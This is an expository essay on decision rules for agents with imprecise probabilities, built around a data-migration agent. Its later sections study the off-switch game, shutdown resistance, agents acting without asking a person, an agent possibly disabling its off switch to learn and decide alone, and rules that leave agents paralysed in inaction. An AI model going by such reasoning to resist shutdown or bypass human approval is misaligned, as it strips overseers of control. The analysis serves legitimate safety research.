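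The set therefore comes from the agent's choices, and it need not match the evidence. If an agent's evidence supports probabilities from 0.05 to 0.30, but it always uses the worst case from 0.10 to 0.20, it still satisfies every axiom. An observer can't use the theorem to tell whether a narrow set reflects good evidence or a bold temperament.

Urn B shows what uncertainty aversion adds. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and red gives an even chance of $100 whichever colour comes up, because the two bets hedge each other. The mixture is therefore worth 50, while either bet alone is worth 30. The standard independence axiom, which allows h to be any act, rules this out. The agent is indifferent between the two bets, so the axiom requires it to remain indifferent after mixing each with the bet on red. But mixing the bet on black with the bet on red gives the hedge, worth 50, while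 mixing the bet on red with itself gives the same bet, worth 30. Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict h to constant acts because these can't hedge anything. They add that a mixture with a constant is easier to picture, so the agent is less likely to reverse its preference.

The main objection to the uncertainty aversion axiom is that it requires pessimism. An agent that follows the Hurwicz rule with λ = 0.3 values each bet on urn B at 58 and the mixture at 50, so it violates the axiom. Yet nothing in the evidence about the urn seems to make this agent irrational. A designer may well want a pessimistic agent when records are at stake, but the utility of −40 already accounts for how bad the loss is. Pessimism about p adds further caution, which needs a separate argument.

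The axiom also relies on Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition of mixtures, which treats the coin flip as if it came after the draw from the urn. If the agent flips the coin first, it ends up with an ordinary bet on urn B, which it then values at 30. Such changes in valuation are part of a wider problem with Γ-maximin over time. Epstein (1999) objects to the setting itself, since applied work more often uses Savage's framework, in which acts lead to outcomes and not to lotteries. Epstein proposes a definition of uncertainty aversion better suited to that framework.

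A different objection applies to certainty independence, which implies that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the ranking. The agent must therefore rank its options the same way when the migration is worth a thousand times as much. But the figure of 0.30 is a judgement about which distributions to take seriously. Someone might accept it for a routine job and want to consider 0.40 when the stakes are far larger, which Γ-maximin with a fixed credal set doesn't allow.

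### Does the midpoint rule bring back the single probability?

The midpoint rule avoids the pessimism of Γ-maximin and satisfies the standard independence axiom. Elga objects that it defeats the purpose of having a range of probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next object from the stranger's bag is toothpaste, which has a probability between 10% and 80%. The midpoint rule tells the agent to pay at most $45 for the ticket. Elga argues that if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is just as odd for the same evidence to support a price of exactly $45.

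*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) gives what may be the best reply, although it makes the point about E-admissibility. An agent can act as if it had a single probability without believing that any single probability is right. If an agent that does have a single probability rejects neither of two options, it must consider them equally good, so a tiny bonus for one would settle the choice. An agent with a range of probabilities may still reject neither after the bonus is added. On this view, the single probability comes from the agent's decision to act consistently, and the evidence doesn't have to support it.

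The reply works for an agent that is free to adopt any number in its range, but it doesn't explain why a rational agent must choose the midpoint. Elga's objection therefore still seems right if the midpoint rule is meant as a requirement of rationality. A company policy such as "use 0.175 for migrations of this kind" is easier to defend, because a policy can be partly arbitrary.

The centre can also be hard to define. In Walley's football example, the midpoints of the three ranges are 5/12 for a win, 3/8 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss. They add up to 23/24, so they don't form a probability distribution, and the agent needs another definition of the centre. The Hurwicz rule with λ = 0.5 avoids this problem by averaging each action's lowest and highest expectations. It always gives the same ranking as the midpoint rule when a single range determines the credal set, as in the migration, but the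 two rules can rank actions differently when there are three or more outcomes.

An agent that uses the midpoint rule also behaves differently from one with a single probability once it starts to learn. Suppose a test gives a warning 80% of the time if the fault is present and 20% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the range of 0.05 to 0.30 becomes roughly 0.17 to 0.63, with a midpoint of 0.40. An agent that began with the single probability 0.175 would now be at 0.46. The range therefore affects behaviour here, though perhaps not in a way that its defenders would want.

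### Would a rule permit its own use?

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes testing decision rules by applying them to themselves. Suppose an agent must settle how it will choose before it knows which decision it will face. A picking strategy names one option for every decision that might come up, and its utility is the utility of the option it picks. A rule is self-undermining if it rejects every strategy that follows the rule, and self-recommending if it permits at least one. A company that deploys one agent on thousands of tasks faces much the same choice when it decides how to build the agent.

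Maximising expected utility passes the test, as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect the state of the world. Γ-maximin can fail it. Pettigrew and colleagues use the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A fair coin determines which of two choices the agent gets:

| Choice | Option that Γ-maximin selects | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| First | £10 if red | £11 if black, £1 otherwise |
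| Second | £10 if black or yellow | £11 if red or yellow, £1 if black |

Γ-maximin picks the £10 option in both choices because it has the higher lower expectation, 3.33 against 1 in the first and 6.67 against 4.33 in the second. Before the coin lands, however, always taking the £10 option is worth £5 on average whichever ball comes up, while always taking the other option is worth £6. Γ-maximin therefore ranks the only strategy that follows its own choices below another strategy. This happens because Γ-maximin favours hedging, which certainty independence was designed to allow. Pettigrew and colleagues show that a case like this can be constructed for any rule that ranks options but violates standard independence. The argument also covers Γ-maximax and, apart from special cases, the Hurwicz rule.

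E-admissibility and maximality do better. If a strategy maximises expected utility under one fixed member of the credal set, both rules permit each action in it and the strategy as a whole. But E-admissibility can permit each action in a strategy and still reject the whole. In the urn example, taking the £10 option in the first choice is best only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and in the second only if it is at least 13/30. Taking the £10 option is E-admissible in each choice separately, but the strategy of taking it in both isn't E-admissible if the agent gives each choice some chance of arising and treats which one it faces as independent of the ball's colour. Maximality also rejects this strategy when the two choices are equally likely, but permits it when the chance of facing the first is only 10%.

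Earlier versions of the test gave harsher results. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, a blog post, considers an event with a probability between 0.30 and 0.40 and decisions with three options, with every set of payoffs equally likely. Interval dominance, Γ-maximin, the Hurwicz rule, E-admissibility and maximality all favour maximising expected utility at 0.35, the midpoint, over themselves. (The Hurwicz rule with equal weights must be an exception, because with only two states it is the same as the midpoint rule.) *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) tests six rules on decisions with two options and finds that only the midpoint rule recommends itself for every range. When Pettigrew added a third option and set the range at 0.3 to 0.6, E-admissibility did better in expectation than maximality under every distribution in the set.

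Those calculations assumed that the agent picks at random among the options a rule permits. Random picking explains much of why E-admissibility and maximality did badly, since it amounts to using different probabilities in different decisions. The 2025 article confirms that both rules often rule out random picking. An agent that follows either rule would do better to pick one distribution from its set and use it for every decision.

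How much a failure should count against a rule is open to dispute. Pettigrew and colleagues argue that a correct theory of rational choice could hardly forbid its own use when an agent can use it without effort or error. A defender of Γ-maximin could reply that the theory covers only ordinary actions, but its proponents present it as a general theory, and the choice between strategies has the same structure as an ordinary bet. A defender could also reply that the agent should change its probabilities when it learns which decision it faces, even though learning this gives it no evidence about the colour of the ball. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it is a serious drawback. The decisions the agent expects to face also matter, because an agent certain that it will face only the first choice has no reason to reject the option Γ-maximin picks.

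The midpoint rule passes because it maximises expected utility under one distribution, which is little reason to prefer the midpoint. An agent that always used p = 0.05, or always used p = 0.30, would pass for the same reason, though the first would run the migration and the second would ask.

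## When do these rules paralyse the agent?

An agent that follows these rules can get stuck in three ways. Its rule may permit several actions and give it no way to choose among them. The rule may always require it to do nothing. Or its range of probabilities may never narrow, however much evidence it collects. Some remedies for the first problem cause the second.

### Several actions stay open

E-admissibility leaves the migration agent with two incomparable actions, running now and asking a person. The agent doesn't prefer either action or consider them equally good, so its preferences are incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that people have incomplete preferences all the time, yet such an agent is irrational under orthodox theory, which contains no advice for it.

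Levi allows the agent to use security as a second test, but doesn't require it. For example, the agent could choose the E-admissible action with the highest lower expectation, which here is asking. Levi also allows other measures of security, such as the worst possible outcome. The test reflects the agent's values, not a pessimistic estimate of p.

The test's weakness is that it applies only to options that are already E-admissible. In Levi's example, the agent can bet on a hypothesis, bet against it, or decline, and each bet wins 55 or loses 45. E-admissibility rules out declining, so the agent takes one of the bets. Without the bet against the hypothesis, declining becomes E-admissible, and the agent refuses the bet on the hypothesis, which it was willing to take before. Levi accepts this. An engineer who added the test as a safeguard might not, since it lets the agent take a bet with a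 lower expectation of −45 when declining would have guaranteed 0.

In Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*, the agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative that is better under every distribution in the credal set. If the status quo is doing nothing, the agent asks, because asking is better by 2 at every p. It doesn't run the migration, which is worth −5 at p = 0.30.

But suppose the evidence and payoffs are the same as before, and a scheduler will start the migration unless the agent intervenes. Running is now the status quo. Asking is better than running only if p is above 0.16, and cancelling only if p is above 0.20. Neither is better under every distribution in the agent's set, so the agent lets the migration run.

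The agent could also pick an action arbitrarily. If it picks at random, chance determines whether the records are put at risk, and inconsistent picks can add up to a loss over a series of bets. The philosopher Sarah Moss proposes that an agent identify with one precise probability when it has to act. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, interprets this as accepting a claim about probabilities for the purpose of acting. The agent's choices are then consistent if it keeps using the same probability, but the evidence doesn't determine which one it should accept.

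Jansen and colleagues offer a less arbitrary tie-breaker, which measures how much of the credal set makes each action best. Running now is best over a stretch of p 0.11 wide and asking over a stretch 0.14 wide, so asking wins. If the range ended at 0.25, running now would win by 0.11 to 0.09. The measure weights each part of the range by its width, but the agent used a range because it had no such weights.

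Picking at random can also lose a lot of value, as an example in Thorstad (2026), *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, shows. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths and to choose among the lengths at random, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game longer. Suppose the short game yields 1 coin and the long game yields c. An agent that picks each half the time averages (1 + c)/2 coins, which is (c − 1)/2 fewer than it would get by always picking the long game. This loss grows without limit as c grows. Whether the safety is worth the lost coins depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments for such resistance don't establish much.

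The agent can also leave the choice to a person. But the person may find the options just as hard to compare, or may know less than the agent, so deferring to them needs its own justification.

### Long-run effects and maximality

Maximality can permit almost any action when distant effects matter. Andreas Mogensen argues this in *Maximal Cluelessness* using a choice between two charities. Preventing malaria does more good in the near term than granting the wishes of sick children, but it also affects population and economic growth far into the future, and nobody knows whether those effects are good on balance. If some reasonable probability distributions favour one charity and others favour the other, maximality permits giving to either.

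Suppose one action is better than another by d in the near term, and the expected long-run difference between them could be anything from −L to L. The total difference then runs from d − L to d + L, so maximality rules out the worse action only if d is greater than L. In the migration, the log is worth 2. If the long-run effects of keeping it had an expected value anywhere from −3 to 3, maximality would no longer rule out the unlogged run. With wide enough ranges, it would rule out none of the five actions.

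Ignorance about p alone doesn't have this effect. Even if p could be anything from 0 to 1, maximality would keep only three of the five actions, because the log would still always help and asking would always be better than doing nothing. (Jansen and colleagues state that under complete ignorance E-admissibility keeps every action that no other action beats in every outcome. Levi's bets are a counterexample, since neither bet beats declining in every outcome, yet declining is never best.) The long-run effects cause trouble because they may differ between the actions, whereas effects that two actions share cancel out.

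The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* identifies two ways to resist the conclusion that the agent is paralysed: reject imprecise probabilities or reject maximality. Someone who rejects imprecise probabilities could insist on a best guess, for example that unknown benefits and harms cancel exactly. But an expected value of exactly zero is still a precise estimate, and it needs evidence of symmetry, not just a lack of evidence. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues against always having a best guess, and warns that severely imprecise estimates may leave people clueless about their effect on the long-term future.

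Changing the rule doesn't help much. With two options, E-admissibility permits the same ones as maximality. Γ-maximin does choose, but its choice depends on the most pessimistic estimate of effects centuries away, which is probably the least reliable number the agent has. A designer can avoid the paralysis by including only the records and the delay in the agent's utility function. That is reasonable for a data migration, but it doesn't solve Mogensen's problem.

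### The rule always chooses inaction

Suppose nobody is available to ask. Doing nothing is worth 0. If u is the upper probability of harm, the lower expectation of running now is 10 − 50u, and that of the partial run is 4 − 20u. Both are negative once u exceeds 0.20, so an agent using Γ-maximin does nothing, whatever the lower probability of harm is.

With the original range of 0.05 to 0.30, Levi's security test and Bewley's rule also lead the agent to do nothing, if doing nothing is the status quo. The agent runs the migration under the midpoint rule and chooses the partial run under minimax regret. The Hurwicz rule stops the agent only if its weight λ on the lower expectation is above 0.6.

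Much of this depends on the assumption that doing nothing is safe. Suppose the old system's disk has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 of failing, which would cause a loss of 20, and either run would prevent that loss. The lower expectation of doing nothing falls from 0 to −10, while running now stays at −5 and the partial run at −2. Γ-maximin therefore selects the partial run instead of doing nothing, and would do so whenever the upper probability of disk failure exceeded 0.10.

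Under Bewley's rule, the agent still does nothing. If q is the probability of disk failure, the partial run is better than doing nothing by 4 − 20p + 20q. This is positive except at the single point p = 0.30 and q = 0.10, where it is zero, so the partial run isn't strictly better under every distribution. Γ-maximin still ranks the partial run above doing nothing, because it compares the partial run at p = 0.30 with doing nothing at q = 0.50.

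Even if a person becomes available again, the disk may fail while the agent waits for an answer. Let r be the upper probability that it does. The lower expectation of asking is then 2 − 20r, which is below the partial run's −2 if r is above 0.20. A designer who gives asking and waiting fixed values, as in the original table, assumes that delay is never dangerous.

### The evidence never narrows the range

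More evidence should eventually allow a cautious agent to act, but whether it does depends on which distributions the agent started with. Suppose the agent can test the migration on copies of the data, and each trial has the same unknown chance of doing harm. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe beliefs about such a chance. Its two parameters here are t, the initial probability of harm, and s, which measures how slowly the distribution changes with new data. After n trials, k of them harmful, the distribution's probability of harm on the next trial is (k + st)/(n + s).

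A fully ignorant agent includes every t between 0 and 1 and every positive s. After 100 harmless trials, the distribution with t = 0.99 and s = 100,000 still gives harm a probability of about 0.989. Distributions with larger s change even less, so the range remains 0 to 1 after any number of trials. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, list this belief inertia among the standard problems with credal sets. They propose credal sets about credal sets, and conjecture that at high enough orders these converge to a uniform distribution over the original set. If they are right, the agent can learn again, but only by returning to something close to the single prior distribution it was trying to avoid.

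Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model is simpler. It includes every t between 0 and 1 but fixes s, which excludes the distributions that barely change with evidence. The agent's probability of harm on the next trial still starts with a range of 0 to 1. After n trials, k of them harmful, the range runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2 and no harm so far, the upper probability is 2/(n + 2).

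| Harmless trials | Upper probability of harm | Lower expectation of running now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −6.7 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 2.3 |

An agent using Γ-maximin needs nine harmless trials before it prefers running now to doing nothing. If it can also ask, which has a guaranteed payoff of 2, it needs eleven before it prefers running to asking. If one trial does harm, it needs fourteen trials in total, including the harmful one, before it prefers running to doing nothing. How long the agent waits depends on s. With s = 1, five harmless trials would be enough for it to prefer running to doing nothing.

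Jansen and colleagues note that the model is equivalent to mixing the observed frequencies with an arbitrary distribution, which has weight s/(n + s). After nine harmless trials with s = 2, Γ-maximin therefore gives a weight of 9/11 to the payoff of 10 and 2/11 to the worst payoff of −40, which yields about 0.9. The worst case gets less weight as data accumulate, which never happens under full ignorance.

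But the trials must resemble the live migration, and the agent must be able to run them safely. If the live migration is the only possible trial, an agent that follows Γ-maximin never runs it, so it never collects the evidence it needs to start.

### Leaving the decision to a person

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses when an agent should defer. It builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016), in which an agent can act, do nothing, or let a person approve the action or switch the agent off. The agent tries to maximise the person's utility but doesn't know what that utility is. In the 2025 version, the agent learns about it from a record of the person's past choices.

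Suppose the migration would erase some old records, and the agent gives a probability of 0.175 that the owner still needs them. Running the migration is worth −40 if the owner needs them and 10 otherwise, so its expected utility is 1.25. If the agent defers, the owner blocks the migration exactly when it would do harm, so deferring is worth 0.825 × 10 = 8.25. In general, if the person always chooses correctly and asking loses no utility, deferring is at least as good as acting or not acting, because the person can pick the better option in each case, while the agent would have to pick one option for all cases.

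If the agent is certain of the owner's utility, deferring to an owner who sometimes errs can only make things worse. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an agent will accept supervision from fallible people only if it is uncertain. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an agent that relied on a single best estimate never deferred. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, however. In the example, deferring is better than running only if the owner errs less than about 46% of the time. If the owner never errs, deferring is better only if asking lowers utility by less than 7.

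The person's preferences may also be incomplete. Benavoli and colleagues represent this with two utilities, and the person calls one option better only if it is better on both. People who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days, so they look error-prone to the agent even if they are perfectly rational. This is a reasonable objection to training language models on forced choices between two answers. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that they can't compare the options.

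The paper then wrongly claims that, if the person is rational and the agent is uncertain, deferring is never dominated, meaning that no alternative has a higher expected value on both utilities. Suppose a new action is equally likely to change the two utilities by 10 and −1 or by −1 and 10. Deferring gains nothing, because the action is never better on both utilities and so the person keeps the status quo. Acting without asking gains an average of 4.5 on each. The claim also fails for the normal distributions used in the paper. If the two gains are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, acting gains an average of 1 on each utility and deferring only about 0.91. The proof assumes that deferring secures the higher value on each utility separately, but it doesn't if the person keeps the status quo whenever the options are incomparable.

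Even where the claim holds, it shows only that the agent may defer, not that it will. When neither action is better on both utilities, the agent in the model stays undecided and does nothing.

The agent in the paper also has a single probability distribution, and only the person's preferences are incomplete. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an agent may not value learning and may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Benavoli and colleagues reply to the related criticism that agents should use sets of probabilities by saying that an agent with one distribution can still learn about a person whose beliefs are imprecise. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent whose own evidence is too limited to justify a single distribution.

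If the person never errs, the basic result also holds for an agent with a set of probabilities, because free deferral is at least as good under every distribution in the set. Errors matter more than before. If the probability that the owner needs the records is between 0.05 and 0.30, deferring is better than running across the whole range only if the owner errs less than about 17% of the time. At error rates between about 17% and 37%, maximality permits both running and deferring, while Γ-maximin still requires deferring.

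It also matters whether the owner makes the decision or only supplies information. I. J. Good's theorem implies that an agent with a single distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, notes that the theorem fails for imprecise probabilities. An agent with a credal set may therefore have a reason to let the owner decide but no reason to ask the owner a question and then decide for itself.

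The person may lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which of two operating systems is running, and the agent knows which one the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
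|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75. The agent therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. Giving the user more information can even make the agent defer less, although it can always safely defer to a user who knows everything it knows. Benavoli and colleagues accept that such differences in belief undermine their guarantees.

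Other assumptions are also doubtful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three authors, concedes that the person and the agent are unlikely to share a known prior in practice. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) say the normal distributions in the original model are typically unrealistic, though the result for a person who never errs doesn't need them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone.

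### Giving shutdown orders priority

Benavoli and colleagues also consider an agent that receives orders to shut down or stay on. It should never block a shutdown ordered by a person, never shut itself down against orders, and rank its tasks the same way in both cases. They show that the last condition splits the agent's utility into a part for shutdown and a part for the task. The agent can satisfy the other two conditions for every task only if the shutdown part depends on the order, for example through a bonus for obeying.

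The bonus for obedience must exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. A bonus of 100 is enough if ignoring an order gains 10 on a single task, but not if it gains 10 on each of eleven tasks. Since no finite bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks, Benavoli and colleagues give obedience lexical priority, which means the agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only if they tie. If a designer can cap the total gain from tasks, a large finite bonus works just as well.

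Thorstad draws a related distinction between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes, or treats the request as evidence of danger, may comply without any special bonus. Thorstad does not show how to train an agent to have such preferences, and neither do Benavoli and colleagues, who leave implementation to future work.

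Lexical priority can also bring back paralysis. Suppose the migration has a one-in-a-million chance of cutting the connection that carries shutdown orders, and doing nothing has no such risk. An agent that compares the probability of obedience first will never migrate, however valuable the migration is. Benavoli and colleagues recognise that a rule against killing has this problem, since it could forbid the agent to drive a car, but they consider shutdown orders clear enough to avoid most of it.

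A credal set makes the problem worse, because two actions tie on obedience only if they have the same probability of obedience under every distribution in the set. Otherwise, either one action ranks higher on obedience alone or the two are incomparable, and task value doesn't count in either case. The designer could let the agent ignore differences below a small threshold, but the agent would then give up a little obedience for task value, which lexical priority was supposed to prevent.

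## Can the agent be led to refuse a sure gain?

An old test of an agent's beliefs is whether a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An agent with a credal set passes if it never pays more for a bet than the bet's lower expectation. Walley calls passing this test "avoiding sure loss".

An agent that never pays more than a bet's lower expectation cannot be led to buy a set of bets that together lose money in every outcome. Suppose P is any distribution in the credal set. Under P, each bet's expected payoff is at least its lower expectation, and so at least the price the agent paid. The expected profit on the whole set of bets is therefore zero or more, whereas it would be negative if the bets together lost money in every outcome. The same reasoning covers an agent that sells bets, provided it never accepts less than the upper expectation.

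In the migration example, suppose one ticket pays 100 if the fault is present and another pays 100 if it is absent, so the pair always pays 100. The agent will pay at most 5 for the first and 70 for the second, so it never spends more than 75 on the pair. It will sell the first for no less than 30 and the second for no less than 95, so if it sells both, it takes in at least 125 before paying out 100.

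The same caution can make the agent turn down a sure gain. Suppose nobody is available to ask, and the script's supplier offers a guarantee that costs 5 if the fault is absent and pays a net 45 if it is present, whether or not the agent runs the migration. Running now is worth 10 − 50p and the guarantee is worth 50p − 5. Their lower expectations are −5 and −2.5, so an agent that applies Γ-maximin to each offer separately refuses both, even though accepting both is worth exactly 5 at every p.

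If the supplier sold the two as a package, the agent would accept. The lower expectation of a sum can be higher than the sum of the lower expectations. Here the first is 5 and the second is −7.5. Under a single distribution, expectations add up, so two bets with negative expectations can't have a positive expectation together.

### Elga's two bets

Elga uses a case of this kind to argue against all ranges of probability. Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

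- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent decides whether to take bet A and, immediately afterwards, whether to take bet B. It knows the whole arrangement in advance, learns nothing about H between the two decisions, and cares only about money, valuing every dollar equally. Its probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Taking both bets earns $5 for certain.

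If h is the probability of H, A is worth 15 − 25h and B is worth 25h − 10. An agent with a single probability may sensibly take only B if h is above 0.6, or only A if h is below 0.4, because the one it takes is then worth more than the $5 from taking both. But it never refuses both, because refusing A requires h to be at least 0.6 and refusing B requires h to be at most 0.4.

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, identifies three requirements that Elga places on any rule for acting on a range:

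- Acceptance: the rule must forbid the agent to refuse both bets under the conditions above.
- Imprecision: the rule must not make an agent with a range behave, in every decision, just like an agent with a single probability.
- Separability: the rule must treat B in the same way whether the agent has just refused A or never had the chance to take it.

Elga's case for single probabilities is that no rule meets all three.

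### What each rule does with the bets

| Rule | Judging each bet alone | Taking both choices into account |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | refuses both (−5 and −7.5) | takes both |
| Γ-maximax | takes both (12.5 and 10) | takes A only |
| Midpoint rule | takes both (3.75 and 1.25) | takes both |
| Minimax regret | takes both | takes both |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | permit refusing both | forbid refusing both, if applied to whole plans |

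An agent using minimax regret accepts A because accepting can fall short of the better choice by at most 5, while refusing can fall short by as much as 12.5. It also accepts B, for which the figures are 7.5 and 10.

A Γ-maximin agent chooses differently if it uses backward induction, which means working out the last choice first. If it has accepted A, it would accept B, because accepting guarantees 5 and refusing leaves it with A alone, whose lower expectation is −5. If it has refused A, it would also refuse B, because accepting B has a lower expectation of −7.5 and refusing has 0. The agent's decision about A is therefore a choice between a certain 5 and a certain 0, so it accepts A.

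Foresight works here because Γ-maximin gives every final result a score, and the scores stay the same because the agent learns nothing between the two choices. The agent therefore has the same preferences at both choices. The same is true under Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz rule. This reasoning fails if the agent learns something between choices, and Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that even agents who plan ahead can then give up something for nothing.

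E-admissibility permits the agent to refuse both bets if it applies the rule one step at a time, because refusing A is best at h = 0.8 and refusing B is best at h = 0.1. If the agent compares the four complete plans instead, the rule excludes refusing both, which is $5 worse than accepting both at every h and so is never best.

### What Elga withdrew

Elga originally counted Γ-maximin among the rules that permit refusing both bets. Elga withdraws this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, crediting a long correspondence with Teddy Seidenfeld and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Elga concedes there that the rule "escapes the criticisms" in the original article, but adds that it has other faults, such as sometimes making an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

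With foresight, Γ-maximin meets Acceptance. It also meets Separability, because after refusing A it refuses B, just as it would if B were the only bet. And it meets Imprecision, because it refuses A when A is the only bet and B when B is the only bet, which no single probability allows. Γ-maximin therefore meets all three requirements, which refutes the claim that no rule does. Elga would need an argument other than the two bets to show that Γ-maximin is a bad rule.

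The other substantive correction is to Elga's claim that the midpoint rule makes an agent bet as if it had a precise probability. Sarah Moss found a counterexample. Walley's football match also shows the problem, because the midpoints of the three results' probability ranges add up to less than 1. Suppose there is a ticket for each result that pays $24 if that result occurs. An agent that prices each ticket using the midpoint for its result values the three at $10, $9 and $4. It would sell each for ten cents more, take in $23.30 and then pay out $24 whatever the result. So this version of the midpoint rule takes both of Elga's bets but fails the older test of avoiding sure loss. An agent that first settles on one central distribution and derives all its prices from it neither refuses a sure gain nor accepts a sure loss.

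### Can the agent predict its own choice?

To use Γ-maximin here, the agent must know how it will respond to B. As Chandler notes in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, this means it must be certain that it will choose rationally, that its range for H won't change and that it will remember what it did with A. Under these conditions, an agent using Γ-maximin accepts at least one bet, whatever its range for H. If the lower probability of H is above 0.4, B has a positive lower expectation, so an agent that has refused A accepts B. If the lower probability is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lower expectation of at most 0, while accepting A secures at least 5.

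Chandler leaves the case of Γ-maximax open, but an agent that follows this rule won't refuse both bets either. It refuses B after refusing A only if the upper probability of H is at most 0.4. In that case A is worth at least 5 under every distribution in the set, so the agent would have accepted A.

The extra conditions don't rescue E-admissibility. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever it does with A. If H is certain, accepting A is worth −2.5 on average and refusing it is worth 7.5, so a credal set that includes this distribution permits refusing A. If the set also includes a distribution under which H is certainly false, it then permits refusing B. (Chandler's printed calculation uses the second distribution for the first step, where the figures actually favour accepting A, but the conclusion is correct.)

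Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that the agent can predict its own choice. Suppose someone's probability for rain on a distant date ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and they are offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. They will reliably buy it at 5 cents and refuse it at 90 cents. At 45 cents they decide on a whim, and might well answer differently if asked again five minutes later. Mahtani argues that this instability is characteristic of having a range of probabilities. Accepting B after refusing A amounts to buying such a ticket for 40 cents, which is well inside the range, so the person can't say in advance what they will do.

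Mahtani therefore asks for a rule that allows for unstable betting but still makes it irrational to refuse both bets. Γ-maximin with foresight doesn't meet this demand, and Elga's view has trouble meeting it. If rational people can have single probabilities and still bet erratically, those probabilities don't explain why they would take one of the bets. If they never bet erratically, nearly everyone is irrational in the ordinary sense of the word.

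This is a strong objection to Γ-maximin as a description of people, but it matters less for software. A program that stores a fixed credal set and computes lower expectations from it gives the same answer every time, and it can run the calculation for B before it decides on A. Mahtani's objection still applies if the program estimates its range again for each decision and the estimates vary from run to run.

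### Living with a permissive rule

Defenders of E-admissibility have several replies. The simplest, which Levi gives, is to let the agent refuse both bets. According to Elga, Levi denies that an agent must use the same distribution in two separate decisions, and thinks that such a requirement would impose "an excessive rigidity" on judgements of probability. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule is defective if it requires an agent to take a sure loss, but not if it merely permits one.

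Saying that the rule only permits refusing both bets doesn't help much when building the agent, because the program must choose one of the permitted options. If it chooses between them at random at each step, with equal probability, it refuses both bets a quarter of the time. If it breaks ties with Levi's security test and applies the test to each bet separately, it refuses both every time. Pettigrew's advice to pick one probability distribution from the set and use it for every decision avoids this problem, because refusing both bets is not the best choice under any single distribution.

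Another reply is to make the agent's earlier choice constrain its later one. On one version, acting narrows the agent's range of probabilities. Refusing A would remove every distribution that favoured A, leaving a range of 0.6 to 0.8, under which B is clearly worth taking. Elga objects that beliefs should not change without evidence. If choices narrowed beliefs in this way, someone who put on an uncomfortable rain poncho would have to become confident of rain.

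Alternatively, the agent can keep its beliefs and stick to a plan. It may plan to refuse A and accept B, but once it has refused A, it must accept B. This is called resolute choice, and it amounts to applying E-admissibility to whole plans.

Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is considering B, and in the other B is the only bet she is ever offered. Accepting B has the same consequences for her in both situations, and so does refusing it, so Elga argues that rationality can't require her to accept B in only one of them. If she dislikes breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which changes the example. If she doesn't, Elga sees no more reason for her to follow a rule against breaking plans than a rule against breaking mirrors.

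### Looking forward without looking back

Sud tries to satisfy Elga on this point. Under separability, Sally's past choices don't affect what she should do, but she can still consider her future ones. Sud's rule, Forward Looking, permits an action on two conditions. First, the action must begin a plan, from now on, that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Second, if later permitted choices might not lead from this action to such a plan, there must be no alternative action that leads to one whatever permitted choices follow.

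If the agent accepts A, it ends up with either both bets or A alone, and each of these plans is best under some distribution. If it refuses A, it might end up refusing both bets, which is not best under any distribution. The agent must therefore accept A, and may then accept or refuse B. The rule meets all three of Elga's requirements and still leaves B optional when B is the only bet. Sud proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with an inadmissible plan in any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition.

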